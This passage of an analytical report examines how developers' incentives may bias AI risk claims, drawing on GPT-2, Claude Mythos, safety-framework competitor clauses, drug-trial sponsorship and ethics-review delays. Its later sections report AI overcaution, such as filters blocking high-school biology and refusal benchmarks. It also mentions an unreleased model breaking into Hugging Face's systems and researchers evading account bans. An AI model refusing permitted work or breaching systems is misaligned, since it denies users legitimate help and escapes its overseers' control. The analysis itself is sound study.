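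Other comparisons suggest the companies were too relaxed. OpenAI had rated o3 below its high-risk level for biology, but o3 was one of the models that helped novices outscore experts in Zhang and colleagues' study. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from several developers, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The lab could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, though it said firmer conclusions would require more detailed work.

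None of this is a clear contradiction. OpenAI's high-risk level concerns meaningful help with severe harm, while Zhang and colleagues measured answers to test questions. A model could also cross Shanghai AI Lab's warning level without reaching OpenAI's high-risk level.

Clear disagreements between AI companies and outside evaluators may be rare partly because the evaluators seldom get the chance to find them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can usually only question a model and read its answers, not examine how it works inside. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing*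 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says developers can also influence the timing and scope of outsiders' published assessments when these rely on confidential information. The lack of public disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the companies' own tests are accurate.

### What drug trials add

Medicine has enough independent trials to measure the effect of a sponsor's interest. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked, so if half of the other studies found that it worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

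The industry-funded studies were as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, so poor technique did not explain the gap. They were also better at concealing from participants and researchers who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard quality checks miss. The bias could come from choosing a weak comparison treatment or a convenient outcome to measure, and misuse trials involve similar choices. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a treatment to work, in which case some of the gap is not bias.

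The parallel with medicine is weakest on harms, which matter most for misuse. The figure of 1.27 covers only benefits. For harms, the industry-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results, but only four papers had made that comparison, and the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsors might play down side effects considerably or not at all. The 1.27 figure therefore can't be applied to AI companies' estimates of misuse.

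Drug companies and AI companies also have different incentives. A drug company has to show that its product works, so a small, careless trial is a risk to it, because a real benefit may not reach statistical significance. An AI company testing for misuse hopes to find no effect, and a small trial makes that result more likely. Drug regulators can also refuse to approve a medicine until they have adequate evidence, whereas the companies or their advisers set the thresholds in the AI trials above. Both differences leave more room for bias in AI. However, an AI company that wrongly clears a model might face a public disaster traceable to it, while a slightly ineffective drug may go unnoticed for years. How these differences balance out is unknown, because there are far too few independent misuse trials to repeat Cochrane's comparison.

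### If a competitor goes first

An accurate test does little to protect people if the company relaxes the rules that depend on it. Several companies have reserved the right to do this in response to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

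A researcher reasons the same way when a rival is about to publish, and the reasoning is sometimes sound. But the company would be losing business to the rival when it judged whether the rival's system was a real substitute. The promise to remain more protective stops two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, but both could still move towards the standards of a third company that has no such clause.

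GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, arguing mainly that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision that took effect in July 2026, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and a section on external review of the company's risk reports.

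The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described some of its protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did.

These policies don't show that anyone has understated a risk. A company can rate a model as dangerous, say so publicly and still release it because a competitor has released something similar. In the framework described earlier, competition has then changed the company's threshold for release, and better testing would not reverse that change.

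Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had found that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting the framework. Admitting that Astra might be at the critical level went against OpenAI's interests, since that level requires safeguards during development. But the rewrite also allowed OpenAI to change what the rating required after it knew which model the new rules would apply to. There may be good reasons for a rewrite, since OpenAI drafted the old rules before it had a model at that level. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had loosened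 the rules by applying the old and new versions to Astra and comparing what each required.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson knew better than almost anyone how the company turned test results into published reports, so his criticism carries more weight than an outsider's. But his complaint is about the culture in general, not a specific result that OpenAI softened or left out. Only people with access to the internal findings could check for that, by comparing them with the published reports.

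## When researchers and companies gain by overstating danger

A company that calls its own model dangerous appears to speak against its interest, so people tend to trust its warnings more than its reassurances. That makes sense only if the company loses more from the warning than it gains. A developer that profits when people think its technology is dangerous has a reason to overstate the harm it could do, as do some people who don't develop AI.

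Publicity is the most obvious gain. A model that can break into banks must be capable, so a warning about it also advertises it to customers and investors. A company that doesn't want competitors to copy its methods can also give protecting the public as a more respectable reason for secrecy. Warnings may also lead to rules that burden rivals. If the law required developers to cut off abusive users, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply fairly cheaply, while a developer that had published its model's weights could not comply. People who study risk also need grants, jobs and attention, which are easier to get when the danger looks large.

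Just as self-selection can make the people who build a technology too optimistic, it can make those who study its risks too pessimistic, without any insincerity. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that people who have issued a few warnings feel obliged to stay consistent with them. (A company that teaches people to build AI has its own reasons to dislike alarm.)

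### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent news story about them. AI researchers normally shared their models, but OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI did publish a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size.

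OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the problem first.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of its text generator. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also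 spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton reported in a blog post that his colleague Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of using its model's danger as clickbait. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. He wrote that OpenAI's staff often spoke about misuse and could well have been alarmed by the model's fake articles, but that the lab also had a record of using safety to promote immature work. He expected any of dozens of other groups to produce something similar within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding the model would achieve.

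OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never meant to call GPT-2 dangerous. They said they had only been unable to rule out that it was, and were more concerned about text generators in general. That claim is much weaker than the one in the headlines, which brought OpenAI publicity.

In Shevlane's interviews, a senior OpenAI staff member he calls CAMERON recalled colleagues urging the lab not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. CAMERON later generated fake news about Brexit, and the samples he posted alarmed colleagues further. But he also called the decision "a symbolic thing", meant to change how the field published its work before stronger models arrived. When a Google team listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting application of its own model, CAMERON and others wanted to be the first to frame the subject.

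These recollections come from people with a reason to describe their motives kindly. Still, their admission that they wanted to shape the debate is easier to believe because it is less flattering than the story about elections. They were evidently sincerely worried and also wanted influence. OpenAI was raising capital that year, so critics suspected that its motive was to attract investment, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

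### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In May 2019 OpenAI published a larger version of GPT-2 and offered the two largest versions to partners working on defences. It published the second largest in August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of that version could still change the company's plans for the full model, which it released in November. By then other groups had published larger models, and two master's students at Brown University had undermined OpenAI's secrecy by releasing a copy of GPT-2, which they built because OpenAI did not give them access to the original they wanted to study.

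In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), attributed this discussion to media attention after the model was announced. The publicity may therefore have created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was monitoring. OpenAI also judged in the report that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had first thought.

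There was some evidence of danger, though. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists and two other ideological groups, and found that these versions could produce synthetic propaganda. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because its text scored only slightly higher than the second largest version's.

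The lack of observed misuse doesn't prove that the warning was exaggerated. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, which may have prevented misuse. It also conceded that it could not know about every threat. But nothing it found supported the claim that this model had been too dangerous to publish.

### The pretext problem

The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote about the dispute in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), shortly before the full release. She described what she called the pretext problem. Once a field accepts danger as a good reason for secrecy, a developer can overstate the danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Crootof had herself commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, and she thanked two of its staff for conversations that informed her article.

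She proposed that developers who withhold a system should still disclose what it can do and why they are withholding it. Others could then weigh how credible the danger is against the commercial value of secrecy, and publicly criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test". She expected this criticism to gradually clarify the norms.

OpenAI met part of this standard. It published GPT-2's test scores and admitted that it had chosen the sample texts by hand, that a good sample usually took several tries, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A lab that wanted only to impress people would probably have left those admissions out. But outsiders could do little to test the claim about fake news. Rowan Zellers at the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team only very restricted access. They could use a demonstration of a smaller version,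 but could not change how it generated text. The team built its own fake-news generator, Grover, instead.

The release of the full GPT-2 model also counts against a commercial pretext, because OpenAI would probably not have given the model away nine months later if it had been withholding it for profit. Its decision about the next model, GPT-3, is harder to judge. OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model through a paid service, which gave the company more control over misuse and also brought in revenue. When a decision serves both safety and profit, outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone which of them motivated it.

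Companies can also find respectable reasons for publishing. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, he later justified the immediate release of his own team's model, CTRL, by arguing that these models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to build defences. He may have sincerely changed his mind about the danger, but he favoured release both times.

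Salesforce also wrote that experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, had reviewed the release. Shevlane found that the partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation. Salesforce answered the questions privately and told him that the answers were confidential. Crootof's remedy would apply here too, because a developer's reasons for thinking a release is safe are of little use to people who cannot examine them.

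### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

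The suspicions of 2019 returned with Anthropic's Mythos model. One sceptic, whom Marcus quotes in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, suspected the model was overhyped because outsiders could not evaluate it and Anthropic had not made clear what role humans played. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on AI risk, and critics had called his video about the model alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question. His doubt is more informative than confidence would have been, because his organisation's cause benefits from alarm.

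This time, however, a government evaluator had tested the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute described the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving quickly. The model did significantly better in simulated multi-step attacks. But as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems.

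In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding software flaws from working out how to exploit them, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

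Some people had claimed that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, and Epoch AI found an innocent explanation. These people were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or at older tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a gap between the models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. If a company spends three times as much and finds three times as many flaws, its new model may be no better than its old one. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of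 code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so the result depends on how much AISLE's test narrowed the search.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

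Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just "hype", and that software makers would have to patch flaws much faster if everyone had access to such abilities. It thought the main improvement in finding flaws was probably that the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save human time. Some of the evidence came from interested parties, including Anthropic and the companies with early access. But the UK institute's results also supported the claim of a real advance.

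None of this shows what Anthropic's motives were. The restriction delayed sales, and the credits cost the company something, although they also introduced large organisations to its product. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The two-month gap would have given defenders time to patch their software and Anthropic time to build the safeguards, but it would also have suited a company that wanted to build demand. People can use Epoch AI's review to judge the danger without first deciding whether they trust Anthropic.

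### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known version of the charge concerns regulation. In October 2025 Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

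That autumn, LeCun also accused people who wanted regulatory capture of using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He was still at Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His essay had asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes. Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Anthropic's actions are better evidence of whether it is seeking regulatory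 capture than its declarations of good faith, because a company pursuing capture would make such declarations too.

The charge that Anthropic wants rules that hurt start-ups fits poorly with its endorsement of California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it applies to Anthropic and spares nearly every start-up. A weaker version of the charge still holds, because compliance takes a larger share of revenue from a company just above that threshold than from a much larger one. An annual cost of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. The law also gives little support to LeCun's version of the charge, because it mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which they can do whether or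 not they publish their models' weights.

The charge also implies that Anthropic would avoid expensive precautions unless they applied to its rivals too. The company's record is mixed. It adopted stricter safeguards in 2025 and held back Mythos Preview in 2026, although no law required either. Between those two decisions, it dropped its pledge to pause development. A company might relax its own limits while asking for rules that cover everyone because it was using fear to burden its rivals, or because it sincerely feared the technology and thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

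Finally, if the warnings were only a way to get regulation, many should fail when outsiders check them. The warning about Mythos Preview largely held up. Two months later, the administration that Sacks had advised set up its voluntary checks of models before release, which put no burden on Anthropic's rivals. The record as a whole fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic's warnings are mainly a scheme against start-ups, though it doesn't rule out that the company knowingly benefits from them.

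### Judging a warning

Readers can ask whether the person giving a warning would gain if people believed it, and whether outsiders can check it. Readers need to ask about each claim separately, because the same company can gain from one warning and lose from another. A developer may attract customers by saying that its model can break into computers, but it is unlikely to attract any by admitting that criminals got past its safeguards.

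A warning can be much weaker evidence of danger when the company issuing it gains from alarm. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that a company always warns about the dangerous ones. If it has nothing to gain from alarm and wrongly warns about only 5% of safe models, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. If the company likes the publicity and warns about half of its safe models, a warning raises the chance only to 18%. If an independent test that gives the right answer nine times out of ten also finds the model dangerous, the chance rises from 18% to 67%, close to what a warning alone gives when the company has nothing to gain.

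The same questions apply to people who accuse others of fear-mongering. Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and investors in start-ups tend to gain if the public distrusts calls for regulation. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic's leaders privately intend, but they can read a state law, count the companies it covers and estimate what it would cost them. *The Psychology of AI Doom* likewise recommends debating what a policy would do, because although it lists several motives for exaggerating the danger of AI, it acknowledges that any one person's motives are hard to guess.

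## Why review bodies may restrict too much

A reviewer who expects blame for harmful approvals but not for harmful refusals may restrict too much, even without gaining anything from alarm. If an ethics committee approves a drug trial and a volunteer dies, the family, the newspapers and the lawyers can find out who signed the approval. If the committee rejects a trial that would have led to a cure, neither the committee nor the patients who would have lived ever learn what was lost.

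FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. When the agency lets a bad drug through, journalists can find the victims and write about them, but the people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center likewise claims that fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that products will do no harm. Both organisations favour lighter regulation, and neither measures blame. Their logic is still sound and matches the earlier model, where a reviewer who bore a fifth of the harm and received a hundredth of the benefit set the threshold far too low.

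### Paperwork, remit and appeal

Fear of blame also affects what reviewers ask for. A reviewer can request an extra document with almost no effort and point to it as proof of diligence if something goes wrong, but the researcher has to spend time producing it. In 2011 the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider described how such requests had changed American medical research. Scientists had once sought ethics approval while they were still working out the details of a study. By 2011 committees wanted to see the final sample size calculations and the exact wording of newspaper advertisements, so researchers had to finish the whole plan, then stop and wait for approval. Whitney and Schneider cited scattered data suggesting that compliance could take up to 15% of a research budget.

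Reviewers who may be blamed for anything they overlook also have a reason to review more. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections halted a project in which Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, was trying to prevent infections in intensive care units. Hospital staff followed a checklist of ordinary precautions, such as washing their hands before inserting a catheter, and the project recorded how many patients became infected. The office applied rules written to protect patients from experiments, treating the project as research on human subjects that needed fuller ethical review. After public criticism, it let the work resume early in 2008. The number of infections the halt caused is unknown, because hospitals could follow the checklist without joining a study.

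Appeals could correct some of these errors, but under US rules a university's officials may not approve a study that its ethics committee has rejected, though they may stop one that it has approved. The researcher can answer the committee's objections and try again, but nobody else has to examine the refusal. A committee may therefore never find out that it is too strict, though it will eventually hear if it is too lax.

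### Counting the lives lost to delay

Whitney and Schneider tried to estimate how many people die because ethics review delays medical research. They used the ISIS-2 trial, which tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Together the drugs cut deaths from vascular causes over the next five weeks by 42%. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be part of a study, whereas American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled 177 patients a month, and the much larger United States enrolled 12. If the United States had matched the British figure, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.

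Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out the resulting calculation for American patients:

19,633 eligible patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

The uptake figure allows for patients who would not have received the treatment even after the trial. (The inputs are rounded, and as printed they multiply to almost 6,600.) The estimate depends heavily on the length of the delay. If American doctors had enrolled patients at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and the same formula would give more than 16,000 lives.

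Hunter objects that at least some, and perhaps most, of this delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which doctors owe them whether or not a committee insists. The time a committee takes is a fairer measure. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 back with the researchers. By the same formula, a 77-day delay to ISIS-2 would have caused 2,087 deaths, and the committee's 45 days alone about 1,200. ISIS-2 was also an exceptional trial. Delaying a trial of a treatment that turns out not to work causes no deaths, unless doctors are already using the treatment and it does harm.

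Hunter mainly objects that researchers waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This is a reply to the claim that review destroys research, but not to the claim that it delays research. If every result reaches patients 77 days late, medicine is always 77 days behind where it could have been, even if no researcher is idle. In 2007, Christie, Gabriel and Dear estimated the effect of such a delay on Australian cancer patients. Better survival was saving about 360 more patients each year, so two months of review would lead to about 60 more deaths a year. This assumes that all of the improvement came from research that Australian committees had delayed. Much of it must have come from abroad or had other causes, so the real figure is probably well below 60.

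Hunter also concedes that his argument may fail if review changes the kind of research people do. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, claims that it does, because scientists turn to animal experiments when approval for those is easier to get. Rice is an anaesthetist giving his opinion, but such a shift would be a loss that counting days in review could not detect.

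These figures cover only the drawbacks of ethics committees. Judging the committees overall would also require knowing how many lives they save, and there is little evidence about that. Hunter cites a study of committees' decision letters, from which one can infer that most of the harms they prevented were relatively minor. Serious harms may be rare among them because committees deter people from proposing dangerous studies at all. The estimates do show that delay can cause enough deaths to be a scandal if the victims could be identified, but they can't show that committees restrict too much on balance.

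### Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others

Drug approval offers a better test, because researchers can estimate the harm done both by approving a drug that doesn't work and by rejecting one that does. By convention, a useless drug must have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated which limit would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019).

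An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method in detail. Each error has a cost per patient on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, which Montazerhodjat and Lo put at 0.07 for every disease. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, and its cost is

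(deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

They assumed that a new drug is as likely to work as not and multiplied the costs by the number of patients. They added the cost of the trial, since a larger trial exposes more people to a bad drug or keeps a good one from the public for longer. Then they looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. The table gives some of the 2015 results.

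| Disease | Cost per patient of rejecting an effective drug | Best chance of approving a useless one |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. In the 2019 version, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

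Fear of blame only partly explains this pattern. A regulator who cared only about avoiding scandal would be too strict about every disease, whereas one who applied a single convention to all of them would be too strict about some and too lenient about others. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the convention came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has quite different consequences. The Mercatus Center cites their paper to support its claim about blame, but they calculated what the standard should be and did not study why the FDA uses its current one.

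The case for looser standards also rests on the generous assumption that an effective drug would remove the whole burden of a disease, so that whole burden is counted as the harm of rejecting the drug. Many new cancer drugs add only months of life. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm of rejecting it would fall from 0.71 to 0.07, the same as the harm of approving a useless one, and most of the argument for a 28% threshold would disappear. At least one of the two authors also disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship. The FDA has since become more open to this family of methods. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's draft guidance of that year gives companies more flexibility in return for closer scrutiny of a trial's design before the trial begins.

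### When an AI company reviews its users' research

A company that filters the questions scientists ask its model acts as a review body for their research. The scientists can at least see that the company has refused them, but the patients who might have benefited from their work cannot.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very broad filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic, and that it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In an unsigned test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology (one was about natural selection among giraffes) and 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none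 of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The difference between school biology and virology could be chance, since a gap that large in either direction would arise about one time in ten. But because the filter blocked all 15 school biology questions, it was clearly responding to their subject rather than to any danger they posed.

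In August Anthropic retrained the filter and reported that it now diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Fear of blame may explain why the original filter restricted biologists too much, but so may a commercial interest in early release. Anthropic wrote that the alternative to that filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. The crude filter let the company offer the model to everyone else in the meantime.

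Complaints continued in September, when Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick published *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Their question concerned clinical metagenomics, which identifies the microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing all the DNA in it. Most of that DNA is the patient's own, but a soap-like substance called saponin can break open the human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA. They asked several models how this works and why it works best in a salty solution. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert in the subject, graded the answers between 60% and 85%.

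The refusal looks like a mistake, since the technique helps to diagnose infections. But one refusal in one attempt is compatible with a true refusal rate of anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Constantinides and Quick call it a "single example", and they found Claude's filters erratic even within the same model. They were already frustrated with the filters when they published the example, and people rarely publish questions that a model answered without trouble.

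### Measured rates of false alarms

The companies' own figures are much lower. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, an online review of Anthropic's tests, three of the company's earlier models refused between 0.05% and 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model. But Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than the model before it, while refusing more legitimate ones. For Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and said this would continue to block some harmless uses.

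Outside testers who focused on biology found far higher refusal rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a danger hidden in the attached data. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, probably because most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to the wording of a request before the model had examined the data. For example, a paper about antivenom mentions toxins, while a request to produce an unnamed protein from a file sounds harmless even if the protein is a toxin.

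Both sets of figures may be right. An average over many sensitive subjects can hide a high rate in one of them. Agents also work in steps, and a refusal at any step can end the task. If a filter wrongly stops 5% of steps, and its errors are independent, a ten-step task will fail 40% of the time. Interests may also help explain the difference. Anthropic would like its filters to look precise, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* has several authors, including Wintermute and Bhasin, who work for biotechnology firms that would benefit from looser filters.

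A raw refusal rate cannot show whether a model is too strict, because it includes correct refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 47 sets of three requests that are alike except for the protein, which is harmless, borderline or dual-use. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Each model's score is the share of dual-use requests it refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting any better at refusing dual-use requests.

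However, these tests count different refusals as false alarms. One routine task in *BioSecBench-Refusal* is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as people do when they develop antivenom. Weidener and colleagues put proteins classed as toxins in the dual-use group, where a refusal improves the model's score, and one of their requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. A model that refused to help with an antidote could therefore look too strict in one test and suitably cautious in the other. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by sorting their 542 questions into three groups. They think any model should answer 144 of them, only models for vetted scientists should answer another 149, and models should refuse the other 249 for nearly everyone.

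A very low rate of refusing legitimate plans can also reflect an easy test. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens plans for rewriting genomes, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1% if real plans resemble the test set. But the developers built the test plans from fixed templates, and outside the set they found two kinds of phrasing that made the program refuse harmless plans. They corrected both problems, but real scientists will think of other phrasings.

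### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence in favour of caution. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one case, in May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on making chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work could help to develop vaccines, and the disease has no licensed treatment. But the researchers, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic found that they were using a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their locations. It banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would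 refuse.

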